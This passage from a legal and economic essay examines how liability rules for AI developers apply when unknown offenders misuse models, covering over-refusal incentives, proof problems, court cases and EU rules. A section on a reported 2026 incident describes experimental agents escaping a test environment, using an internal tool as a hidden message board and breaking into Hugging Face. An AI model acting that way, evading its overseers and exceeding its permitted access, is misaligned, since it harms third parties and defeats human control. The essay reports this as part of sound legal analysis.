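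If the website's owner hosts the photographs herself and is strictly liable, she will choose A. The average photograph is worth $120 to her with A and $110 with B, after subtracting the cost of screening, the lost photographs and the remaining liability. A hosting company that charges a flat fee loses nothing when it removes a lawful photograph, and considers only the screening cost and the liability. These total $70 with A and $60 with B, so it will choose B.

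In this example the company would choose A if it received more than half of each photograph's value, because it would then lose enough from B's mistakes. An AI developer's share may be much smaller. Developers often charge business customers by use, so they lose some income with every refusal, but a request that earns them a few cents may be worth hundreds of dollars to the customer. A security tester who asks for help breaking into her own employer's network may send much the same prompt as a criminal, and a developer that faces a large claim for helping the criminal will be tempted to refuse both.

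Competition should discourage a developer from refusing too often, since customers can leave, but competitors that face the same liability will have the same reason to refuse. Hamdani suggests other remedies, including smaller penalties, rules for the company's contracts with its customers, and having a court or regulator decide how much monitoring is enough. Smaller penalties work properly only if the company loses money on each item it blocks, as an auction site does.

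Lichtman and Posner think the danger is exaggerated. Crime also drives users away, and it affects careful and careless people alike, whereas a provider facing liability can charge risky customers more. Developers also have better options than refusing everyone. In February 2026 OpenAI introduced a scheme that lets people verify their identity to use its models for high-risk cybersecurity work. In June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that pass queries on some topics to a less capable model. These measures reduce the burden on lawful users but don't remove it, because some people have good reasons not to identify themselves. A criminal with stolen documents may also pass the identity check.

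### Benefits that developers don't receive

Refusals also hurt people who never use the model. If it helps a programmer fix a flaw in hospital software, the patients benefit, but neither they nor the hospital pays the model's developer. Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability for misuse because it would make developers pay for all the harm their models cause, although they receive only part of the benefit.

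In one of his examples, a model teaches programming so well that a beginner can use the lessons to break into someone's cryptocurrency wallet and empty it. The same lessons would help thousands of honest students. If the developer has to compensate the wallet's owner, it has a reason to make the model teach less well. He also points to vaccines, where liability probably drove useful products off the market until US legislation protected the manufacturers.

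Economists usually reply that the government should subsidise an activity with wide benefits and still make the people who carry it out pay for the harm they cause. Lichtman and Posner compare internet providers to restaurants, which bring customers to neighbouring shops but still have to follow the health code.

Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't change how the model behaves. Even a heavily subsidised developer would save money by having its model refuse a risky request for code. The subsidy would have to reward useful answers to particular kinds of request, and it's hard to imagine a government agency doing that well.

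His answer is convincing for general-purpose models, but much less so for products with few lawful uses. If an app for making nude images of strangers left the market because of liability, the public would lose little. This is a reason to vary the rule by product instead of choosing one for all of AI.

### Careless victims

Heaton points out that companies have less reason to fix their payment processes if someone else will repay them. Suppose a company has a 1 per cent chance each year of losing $25 million to an impersonator, which is an expected loss of $250,000 a year. It could eliminate the risk for $20,000 by phoning back before large transfers. If a developer had to repay everything, the company would save $20,000 by not making the calls.

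Lichtman and Posner acknowledge that liability can have this effect, but they point out that the law already deals with it in road accidents. Nobody thinks drivers should be immune because pedestrians can look before they cross. Instead, courts reduce or refuse compensation to careless pedestrians.

A fairly small reduction in compensation may be enough. If the company in the example bore 10 per cent of any loss, its expected cost would be $25,000 a year, and phoning back would be worthwhile again. The company would also be unwise to rely on compensation from a developer it may never identify, so banks are a better test of the objection.

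A person can't take a comparable precaution against sexual deepfakes, short of keeping all photographs of herself off the internet. The objection is therefore strongest for corporate payment fraud, where victims can easily protect themselves, and has almost no force for image abuse.

### Less testing and fewer records

Tests for dangerous abilities can create evidence against the developer. If a test shows that a model can write working malware and a victim later sues, the result helps prove that the model could have caused the damage and that the developer knew of the danger. Such knowledge can lead to punitive damages, which courts add to compensation as a punishment. A developer that cares only about profit may therefore prefer not to test. Ramakrishnan finds this especially worrying in AI because governments and outside researchers depend heavily on developers to discover the risks.

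Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would solve only part of the problem, even though the developer would have to pay whether or not it knew. Juries would still award more against a company that had ignored a warning. And if victims no longer had to prove carelessness, proof that the model caused the harm would become more valuable to them, and so more dangerous for the developer to create.

A developer that publishes its model's weights keeps no logs that could help a victim prove which model the attacker used. Strict liability could therefore reward developers for publishing weights, even though this makes a model harder to control. A negligence rule creates the same incentive, but a court could also find that releasing the weights was itself careless.

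Companies have restructured to avoid liability before. *A Gatekeeper Approach to Product Liability for Amazon* (Martin, 2021) reports that Amazon routinely avoided strict liability for other sellers' defective goods by arranging its business so that it was legally neither a seller nor a distributor. Lichtman and Posner describe taxi companies that make each cab a separate corporation. They want courts to be sceptical of any company that chose to be unable to detect wrongdoing, and they quote a ruling that a file-sharing service could not avoid liability by using encryption to keep itself from knowing what its users did.

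Another approach is to make a gatekeeper act on weaker suspicions, so that it gains less by staying ignorant. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) describes such a proposal for corporate transactions, in which gatekeepers would report their suspicions to a regulator. For an AI developer, the drawback would be many reports about innocent customers.

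Litigation can also uncover information. A person who sues for negligence has to investigate what the company did. Private lawsuits have helped start car recalls in the United States. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a case about a teenager's suicide, the family alleged that OpenAI had compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly. A claim that didn't depend on fault would have given the family less reason to investigate the testing.

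The size of the effect on testing is hard to estimate, partly because Ramakrishnan reasons mainly from toxic chemicals and other dangerous products. AI developers still publish detailed accounts of how criminals misuse their models, even though a victim's lawyer could use those accounts as evidence. Developers might become more cautious about publishing them if victims started winning cases that way. Legislators can also require disclosure directly, as California and New York now do for the largest developers' safety protocols.

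### Negligence or strict liability?

In simple cases, negligence and strict liability lead to the same precautions. If offenders can't switch, a strictly liable developer will buy the $2 million safeguard because it avoids $5 million in claims. Under negligence, the developer will buy it if it expects that a court would otherwise find it careless.

Strict liability is easier for courts to apply than negligence, because they only have to measure the harm. The developer, which knows its own model better than a court does, decides which safeguards are worthwhile. Under negligence, a judge or jury has to decide what a careful developer would have done, and may get it wrong. But a developer has less reason to block lawful users under negligence, because it doesn't have to pay for crimes that get past reasonable safeguards.

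Developers may take different levels of care under the two rules when the possible harm exceeds their assets. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer worth $5 billion that could cause a $200 billion catastrophe chooses among three safety programmes. The last two columns below add the cost of each programme to the expected loss.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Total cost to society | Total cost to a strictly liable developer |
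|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive programme would be best for society, but because the developer can't lose more than $5 billion, it would choose the basic one. Shavell's problem applies to the developer as well as the fraudster.

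Negligence can do better. If courts treat the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer can spend $50 million on it and owe nothing, which is cheaper than the $60 million total for the basic programme and its liability. But if courts require the comprehensive programme, which costs $200 million, the developer will go back to the basic one. Negligence therefore only partly solves the problem, and Ramakrishnan concludes that governments also need to regulate the most advanced models before anything goes wrong.

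The largest developers could pay for a $25 million fraud like Arup's, so inability to pay is a problem for them mainly in catastrophic cyberattacks. A small app maker might be unable to pay for even one fraud of that size.

Strict liability also differs from negligence in how it affects the amount of an activity people do. A careful driver who takes a longer route for the scenery exposes more pedestrians to danger, but a court is very unlikely to call that negligent. Under strict liability, he would have to take the cost of the extra accidents into account. Similarly, a strictly liable developer that had installed every sensible safeguard would still pay for the remaining harm, so it might raise its prices, offer the model to fewer people or withdraw it.

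Whether that is desirable depends on who else benefits. The figures below are invented and describe a case in which the harm would not happen without the product.

| | General coding assistant | Voice-impersonation service |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's yearly profit before liability | $80 million | $30 million |
| Yearly benefit to everyone else | $500 million | $5 million |
| Harm that remains after sensible safeguards | $95 million | $95 million |
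| Should it exist? | Yes | No |
| Result under strict liability | Developer withdraws it | Developer withdraws it |
| Result under negligence | It continues | It probably continues |

Strict liability gives the wrong result for the coding assistant, and negligence probably gives the wrong result for the impersonation service. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for advanced AI, argues that negligence has this weakness because it concerns the precautions a developer took, not the decision to release a dangerous model. Ramakrishnan disagrees, citing a Pennsylvania decision that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. He is probably right that a court could apply the same reasoning to an extremely dangerous model. A court would have more difficulty with a model that is safe enough for some customers but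 on sale to too many.

Hamdani goes further and argues that third parties such as internet providers shouldn't have to reduce their activity, because their liability is meant to prevent the wrongs they can prevent. This argument suits the coding assistant, since withdrawing it would do far more harm than good, but it suits the impersonation service much less well, because the only effective precaution may be not to sell it.

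Switching to other tools also matters here. If 60 per cent of the harm would have happened anyway, withdrawing the impersonation service would prevent $38 million of harm, only slightly more than the $35 million the service is worth. At 70 per cent, it would prevent $28.5 million, and society would be better off keeping the service.

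## What a victim must prove against a model developer

Liability can change a developer's behaviour only if victims have a realistic chance of winning. In the United States, a victim would mostly rely on tort law, the largely judge-made rules on compensation for harm, which vary from state to state. She must prove each of the points below without being able to question the perpetrator, the one person who knows exactly what happened.

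| What the victim has to establish | What she lacks when nobody can find the offender |
|---|---|
| Someone used an AI model | His testimony and the working files on his computer |
| It was this developer's model | His account, software and payment records |
| The developer owed her a duty of care | Very little, since this is mostly a question of law |
| The developer was careless, or the model was defective | The prompts, which would show which safeguard failed |
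| This caused the harm, despite the crime in between | Evidence of what he would have done if the model had refused |
| The law compensates this kind of loss | Someone else to share the bill |

### Which model was it?

In a case like Arup's, the victim has at most a recording of the fake, and often only an employee's memory of it. An expert can testify that a video is synthetic, but the developer's lawyers can suggest that the fraudster used an actor, ordinary editing software or a competitor's model. The fraudster's laptop would probably show which tool he used, but the victim cannot have it examined if no one has identified him.

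A fraud victim has never seen the conversation that produced the fake, but families who have sued over chatbots can usually get this kind of evidence. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal article, quotes what ChatGPT allegedly wrote to Adam Raine and Zane Shamblin before they killed themselves. Their families could obtain the conversations because Raine and Shamblin were the users.

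### Suing an unnamed defendant to obtain records

A victim could sue the fraudster as "John Doe", as Microsoft did in the Storm-2139 case, and use the lawsuit to find out who he is. In federal court, the two sides ordinarily have to confer before either can demand evidence, but a judge can make an exception for good cause and let the plaintiff send subpoenas, which are orders to hand over evidence. The victim might get an email address from the developer, then subpoena the email company for the next lead. Many courts require some evidence for the claim before they identify an anonymous speaker, but a victim with proof of a fraud could probably meet that requirement.

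The method works only if the victim knows where to send the first subpoena. Microsoft could start with its own records, but Arup would have had to ask every developer of a video model whether its customers had faked a particular meeting, and a judge would probably refuse to allow that. Arup would have done better to start with the banks that received the money.

It's also uncertain what a developer would have to hand over. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally keeps users' messages, though not their account details, out of civil cases, but whether it applies to chatbot conversations is unsettled. A developer that is a defendant may have to produce more. In copyright litigation brought by news publishers, a federal court ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed.

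To sue the developer, a victim must first allege enough facts to make her claim plausible. She may need the developer's records to do this, but be unable to get them until she has brought the claim. Suing the unknown perpetrator as "John Doe" only partly solves this problem. A judge would let her ask the developer who opened the account, because the answer helps to identify the defendant, but probably wouldn't let her ask how the developer tested its safeguards.

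### Market-share liability

If the victim can't identify the model, she might ask the court to divide the loss among all the developers that could have supplied it. The California Supreme Court allowed something similar in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a drug intended to prevent miscarriage, and Sindell developed tumours as an adult. About 200 companies had made the drug, and she couldn't find out which one had made her mother's pills. The court let her sue companies that together held a substantial share of the market. Each had to pay in proportion to its own share unless it proved it hadn't made those pills.

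If a court applied this rule to a $25 million fraud, a developer with 40 per cent of the market would pay $10 million, even if the fraudster had never used its model. If 30 per cent of the market consisted of open-weight models whose publishers the victim couldn't sue, she would recover at most $17.5 million.

Market-share liability made sense for the drug DES because the companies used the same formula. Every pill was equally dangerous, so a company with 10 per cent of sales had created about 10 per cent of the risk. AI models differ in their capabilities and safeguards. A developer that blocks impersonation would pay as much as a competitor with the same market share that doesn't, so it would have less reason to keep blocking it. A court could instead use each developer's share of harmful uses, but nobody has that figure.

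New York's highest court rejected market-share liability for handguns in *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), a case that resembles AI fraud more closely. Shooting victims and their relatives had sued gun manufacturers over careless marketing, though police had recovered only one of the guns. The court reasoned that guns are not identical and that the manufacturers hadn't all marketed them in the same way. Both reasons also apply to AI models. Market-share liability might still work for a narrower group, such as several apps that run the same unmodified model.

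### Duty, and losses that are only financial

People generally owe others a duty to take reasonable care not to injure them or damage their property. The duty is much narrower when the only loss is money. After a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes, local businesses sued the gas company for lost income. The California Supreme Court rejected their negligence claim in 2019 because the leak hadn't injured them or damaged their property.

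Arup's loss was also purely financial, which is a serious obstacle to establishing a duty of care whether or not the fraudster is identified. A patient injured when an AI-assisted attack shut down a hospital could argue for a duty much more easily.

In *Huggins v. Citibank* (2003), an unknown impostor obtained credit cards in Kenneth Huggins's name. Huggins argued that the banks had carelessly enabled the fraud, but South Carolina's highest court held that they owed him no duty because he wasn't their customer. Other courts have recognized a duty, including a federal court in Tennessee, which held in 2007 that a bank had a duty to verify an application before issuing a card. An AI developer is further from the fraud than these banks, since it gave the impostor a tool rather than credit in the victim's name.

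Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the duty to financial and emotional harm when a model behaves much like a human committing a serious wrong. This would help the victim of an agent that steals money on its own initiative. It would help Arup less, because a model that makes a realistic video on request may not have done anything resembling a crime, even though the person who requested it has.

### Carelessness or a defect

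Plaintiffs usually bring several kinds of claims at once. *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes strict liability and negligence claims for defective design and failure to warn, and a claim for "negligent undertaking". The only defendants are OpenAI companies and the chief executive, Sam Altman.

For a design defect, many courts ask whether a different design would have reduced the danger at an acceptable cost. A competitor's model refusing the same request is good evidence for the victim, as it would be in a negligence claim, but she has to know what the request was to make the comparison. Refusing would have been much harder to justify if a fraudster had asked for "a video of our finance chief for a training exercise" than if he had explained his plan.

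A failure-to-warn claim is of little use here, because the user is the criminal and already knows the danger. A claim of negligent undertaking has better prospects. Someone who takes on the job of protecting others can be liable for doing it carelessly, and a developer that promises to detect fraud might have taken on that job. Holding it liable would give other developers a reason to promise less.

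In a product liability claim, the victim may also have to show that a model is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom guide, and a federal appeals court held that product liability did not cover the ideas in the book. A model's advice resembles those ideas, while its failure to stop a dangerous function looks more like a mechanical fault. Ramakrishnan also questions whether product liability applies to open-source releases or models that a developer uses only internally.

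His other proposal concerns malfunctions. If a new car's steering locks, product law can let a jury infer a defect without evidence of exactly what went wrong. He would allow a similar inference in negligence cases if a model does something like a crime or clearly fails to perform as safely as people can legitimately expect. This too would mostly help victims of stray agents, since a model that writes a polite email about bank details hasn't malfunctioned.

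### The crime in between

Courts can hold a careless party liable for a stranger's crime if the crime was foreseeable, especially if the conduct was careless because it risked such a crime. This weakens a developer's likely defence that the criminal, not the model, caused the harm. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), a federal appeals court held a landlord liable for an intruder's attack on a tenant because the landlord had reduced security while crime in the building was rising. Developers would struggle to call fraud unforeseeable, given their own reports on misuse.

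It is harder to prove that better precautions would have prevented the particular crime. Three men assaulted Marianne Saelzler while she was delivering a parcel to a California apartment complex, and police never identified them. She sued the owners over broken gates and a lack of guards, but the California Supreme Court ruled against her in *Saelzler v. Advanced Group 400* (2001). The men might have been tenants, whom no gate would have kept out, and she couldn't prove otherwise without knowing who they were.

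A fraud victim has the same difficulty, because the fraudster might have switched to another model. If 60 per cent of blocked offenders would have succeeded elsewhere, as in the earlier example, the developer can argue that any given victim would probably have lost the money anyway. Under the civil standard of proof, every victim would then lose her case, whereas at 40 per cent every victim could recover her full loss, even though the marginal risk differs only by degree.

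A court might reject this argument, because people who cause harm can't normally escape liability by showing that someone else was ready to cause it. But it's unclear how far that principle helps a victim when the defendant supplied only a tool and the fraudster isn't available to say whether he had tried other tools.

The fraudster's absence can also reduce what the victim collects. Suppose a jury assigns 10 per cent of the fault for a $1 million loss to the developer and 90 per cent to the unknown fraudster. The victim gets $100,000 if each defendant pays only for its own share, but the full $1 million if the developer has to pay for both. States also disagree about whether a jury can assign fault to someone who is unidentified or who acted intentionally.

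### When helping a wrongdoer creates liability

A victim could instead argue that the developer is secondarily liable for helping the criminal. Three recent Supreme Court decisions make that difficult.

*Twitter v. Taamneh* arose from an ISIS attack on an Istanbul nightclub. As Willamette Law Online's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) explains, relatives of a man killed there sued under a statute on aiding terrorism. They argued that ISIS had used the defendants' platforms to recruit and raise money and that the companies had done too little to stop it. Nobody disputed the attacker's identity. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) faulted the lower court for focusing on how valuable the platforms were to ISIS instead of on whether the companies had culpably associated themselves with the attack. This means a victim of AI-enabled fraud could not win just by proving that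 the model was extremely useful to the fraudster.

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Mexico sought damages from gun companies over weapons that reached drug cartels. A federal statute protects gun manufacturers from most suits over crimes committed with their products, so Mexico had to show that they took part in unlawful sales. Writing for a unanimous court, Justice Elena Kagan rejected the idea that a manufacturer is an accomplice of every independent dealer it fails to control, in an opinion excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025). Mexico had not tied the manufacturers to particular illegal sales, which suggests that a claim about misuse in general will fail if the plaintiff can't identify specific wrongdoers. The court did not decide whether the intervening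 crimes had broken the chain of causation, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*.

In *Cox v. Sony*, decided on 25 March 2026, the wrongdoers were much easier to find. Music companies had sent Cox, an internet provider, notices identifying the IP addresses of subscribers who were sharing songs illegally. *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), a case summary, reports 163,148 notices over two years. A jury awarded $1 billion, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the judgment. Seven justices held that a company contributes to copyright infringement only if it encourages infringement or provides a service tailored to it. Continuing to serve known infringers was not enough, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Significantly Narrows Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* (2026). Justice Sonia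 Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed with the result but would have kept other forms of secondary liability available, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026).

If courts extended *Cox* beyond copyright, a developer could escape secondary liability even after ignoring warnings about a specific account. A seller of deepfake software designed for fraud would still be liable. A court could distinguish a model from an internet connection because the model writes the email or makes the video itself. That makes the help more substantial, but it doesn't show that anyone at the company wanted the fraud to succeed.

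None of the three decisions controls an ordinary negligence claim under state law, because *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson* interpreted federal statutes and *Cox* concerned copyright. This helps explain why people suing AI developers tend to allege that the company's own design or conduct was careless.

### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It protects a social network where a fraudster posts a deepfake. Whether it also protects the developer of the model that made the deepfake depends on who provided the content.

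Developers can argue that the user creates the content, because the model only carries out the user's instructions. But Section 230 counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating content as a provider of it. If a user types one sentence and receives a 600-word letter, the developer's system has composed nearly all of it. I find this argument stronger than the developers', though it is weaker for a program that swaps a face the user uploaded. The Supreme Court could have clarified Section 230 in *Gonzalez v. Google* but avoided the question, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*. OpenAI has raised Section 230 as a defence in *Raine*.

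Developers can also raise a First Amendment defense. The amendment doesn't protect fraud, but a developer can argue that a law punishing it for what its model writes would also suppress lawful speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother alleged that a chatbot had contributed to her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed and declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) records that the judge also refused to let the defendants appeal immediately. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court will review the ruling.

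Even if a model's output is speech, the developer may be liable. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court allowed a suit against the publisher of a manual for contract killers, which a murderer had followed. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of its free-speech argument, that it intended to help criminals. The developer of a general-purpose model would not concede that. The free-speech defence also has little relevance to an agent that breaks into a server, since the victim objects to what the agent did rather than what it expressed.

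### Who has sued, and whether the misuser was known

Most of the recent suits are about harm to the chatbot's own users. In February 2026, a San Francisco court coordinated 12 cases alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced delusions or encouraged suicide, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Such cases don't involve an unknown outsider. Even in *Raine*, where OpenAI has argued that the user misused the product, the user's identity is known.

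In two other suits, the person who used ChatGPT and harmed someone else was known. In *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), the plaintiff alleges that her former boyfriend used GPT-4o to write false clinical reports portraying her as disturbed and dangerous. He sent them to her friends, family, colleagues and clients, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026), so she also knows what the model allegedly produced. British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, alleging that the company could have prevented it by warning police about the shooter's use of ChatGPT.

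Litigation over sexual images made with Grok involves an unidentified misuser. Lieff Cabraser, a law firm for the plaintiffs, quotes a woman who says xAI "went silent" when police were looking for the person who had made images of her as a child.

State governments avoid some of these problems. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026 (*Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global, LLC*, 2026), and at least eight states had sued the company by mid-November. An attorney general who alleges that a company deceived consumers doesn't have to trace each injury to a particular conversation. But the penalties usually go to the state, so a suit can discipline a developer without compensating a fraud victim.

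Arup would have to win damages for a financial loss caused by an unknown person using an unknown model, and none of these plaintiffs has to do that. The survival of *Garcia* is therefore weak evidence that Arup could win.

### When the developer's own agents attack

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody has to trace this attack to an unknown perpetrator, because OpenAI trained the models, was running them at the time, and has publicly acknowledged what they did.

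Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI on 29 September over AI agents' breach of Hugging Face. Much of its evidence comes from OpenAI's own technical report and one by METR, which evaluates AI models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). LASST alleges that the agents turned an internal software tool into a hidden message board, used a flaw in it to reach the internet by 26 May and took control of the tool a month later. OpenAI took the tool offline on 5 July and resumed the tests on 7 July. On 10 and 11 July, agents used leaked credentials and a malicious dataset to get into Hugging Face's servers. LASST puts the number of agents at about 700.

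A fraud victim is unlikely to have such detailed evidence. The main dispute is what OpenAI's staff knew. LASST relies on a California hacking statute that covers anyone who "knowingly" accesses a computer without permission, and it argues that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges in *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation* that the company "ignored or missed" the signs. A company that missed the signs may have been careless without knowing that its agents were out of control. OpenAI calls LASST's suit "completely without merit".

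Since January 2026, California law has also barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This removes an obvious defence in the Hugging Face case, but it would help a fraud victim much less, because a developer can still dispute causation and foreseeability and blame another person.

LASST sued under California's Unfair Competition Law and isn't asking for damages. It wasn't the victim of the attack, but the law requires it to show its own injury, so it points to the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing regulators and others about the attack. Hugging Face could bring a stronger claim. The hacking statute lets the owner of an affected computer recover its losses, including the cost of checking for damage, so the usual limits on purely financial harm shouldn't block its claim. Tyler Whitmer, who founded LASST, said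 his group had acted because Hugging Face had not, for what he called "structural reasons".

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had created a public nuisance and misled people about its testing. He wants an injunction, the surrender of profits and penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Those incidents would support his claim that the attack was foreseeable if enough of them happened before July, but the total doesn't show how many did. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit singled out the company for a problem every major lab has identified, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

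A criminal case would be harder to win. The main federal hacking law also requires intent or knowledge. In Tucker's *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026), Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official, doubted that prosecutors could attribute an agent's intentions to the company that ran it. Jack Nelson, a security executive at the software company Ivanti, compared the developer to someone who owns a tiger and leaves the cage unlocked. The comparison suggests negligence, but the owner of a wild animal must generally pay for injuries even if the cage was properly locked. No court has yet decided whether to apply that rule to AI agents.

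### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union has made several of these steps easier, though mostly for losses other than Arup's. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Models released earlier generally remain under the 1985 rules, unless the developer later modifies them substantially.

The new directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It doesn't apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The manufacturer is strictly liable for defects, and a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

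A claimant who presents enough evidence to make her case plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose the evidence it has. The court presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure, the court can presume a defect, causation or both, depending on which the claimant shows to be likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

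These rules would help a victim who has identified the right developer but can't explain how the model failed. They would be much less useful to a victim who doesn't know which model the offender used.

The directive is also clearer than American law about third parties. A manufacturer can't reduce its liability because someone else's act contributed to the damage, as when a hacker exploits a security flaw. But the claimant must still prove that the product was defective. The directive takes account of foreseeable misuse, such as a child's mistake or a worker's lapse of attention, but it's uncertain whether a court would call a model defective because it followed a determined criminal's instructions.

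The directive's largest limitation is the kinds of damage it covers. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property or loss of data. It excludes property and data used only for work, purely financial loss, and invasion of privacy by itself. A company that wires money to a fraudster cannot claim, and neither can a pensioner, unless the fraud also makes him ill. A woman who develops depression after someone circulates sexual deepfakes of her might have a claim.

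In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that could have helped with other losses, because it would have covered claims under national fault-based law. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk AI systems even before a victim sued, and in some cases presumed that the defendant's fault had caused the system's output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, saying it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims of AI fraud in Europe therefore still have to rely mainly on national law, and member states differ on when a careless company must compensate a stranger for lost money.

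## Hosts, app makers and publishers of open-weight models

A victim who can't prove which model an offender used may still be able to name another company that helped. If someone posts a fake nude of her, she can see which platform is showing it. Sexual deepfakes are a good test of what these companies could do, because many of the people who make them are anonymous.

### What each company can see and stop

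A cloud company that rents out computing power knows who pays for a machine and how heavily they use it. It usually doesn't look at what they run on it, and many lawful customers would leave if it did. It can close an account after a complaint, but the images have already been made by then.

The operators of a site that distributes model files know little about its users but may know what a file is for. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) identified nearly 35,000 downloadable model variants built to imitate identifiable people. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times, and 96 per cent of the variants depicted women. Someone with a good home computer could make one from about 20 photographs in 15 minutes. When a file carries an actress's name and explicit sample images, the operators can tell what it is for without monitoring anyone. They can delete the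 file, but not the copies people already have.

An app maker that builds on another firm's model receives the photograph, the request and the result. It also chose which functions to offer. It therefore has the most knowledge and control, but it may be a tiny company abroad.

| | Knowledge of misuse | Control after release | Ability to identify users | Ability to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | Little before a complaint | Can close the account | Knows its customer, if the details are real | Usually good |
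| Model-file site | Often knows a file's purpose | Can stop new downloads only | Poor, especially if downloads need no account | Varies |
| App maker | Can see each request and image | Can block requests or remove the function | Often has an account or payment record | Often poor |
| Publisher of open weights | Almost none | None over existing copies | None | Ranges from large companies to students |

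### The Grok images

One company can fill several of these roles. xAI, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, trained the Grok model, ran it and built the app. The company also belonged to the same corporate group as X, where many of the images appeared.

According to a Virginia lawsuit, Grok offered image generation and editing to all users in December 2025 (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). People could tag the chatbot under a woman's photograph on X and ask it to undress her. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. It estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million were sexualised and that 23,000 appeared to depict children (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse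 images*).

The figure for children is based on about 100 images in the sample, so sampling error alone could make it a fifth too high or too low. The group also counted people in swimwear or underwear as sexualised, so not all of the 3 million images were nudes. But if 1 per cent of them were criminal, police would have had to investigate 30,000 images from an 11-day period.

The company changed the product within weeks, long before any court could have ruled. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans, other countries opened investigations, and the company limited Grok's image generation and editing to paying users. On 14 January, X said it had stopped the Grok account on its platform from putting real people in revealing clothing. Two days later, the California Attorney General sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter.

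Virginia alleges that the payment requirement merely made the images profitable, and that people could still make them on Grok's separate app and website. The requirement probably also made users easier to trace, because subscribers leave billing records.

Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November 2026 under their consumer protection laws. Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation and the surrender of any profits. Both states allege that the company misled the public about its safeguards, so they don't have to identify any users, and neither does Florida in its suit against OpenAI. The people in the images would need private suits to get compensation. One such suit is a proposed class action in San Jose, which two law firms asked to lead in August (O'Brien, 2026, *Two firms take on AI-generated child sexual abuse material*).

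The company blames "bad actors" who worked hard to get around its safeguards, and says it screens every prompt and checks every image. Virginia's best answer is the company's own published instructions for Grok, which allegedly told the model to assume good intent and not to assume that words such as "teenage" meant underage. If so, many users may not have needed to get around any safeguards.

The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) says X had filed three annual risk reports without mentioning Grok. It treats the investigation as still open in early December, nearly a year after the images appeared.

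### Finding the people who used Grok

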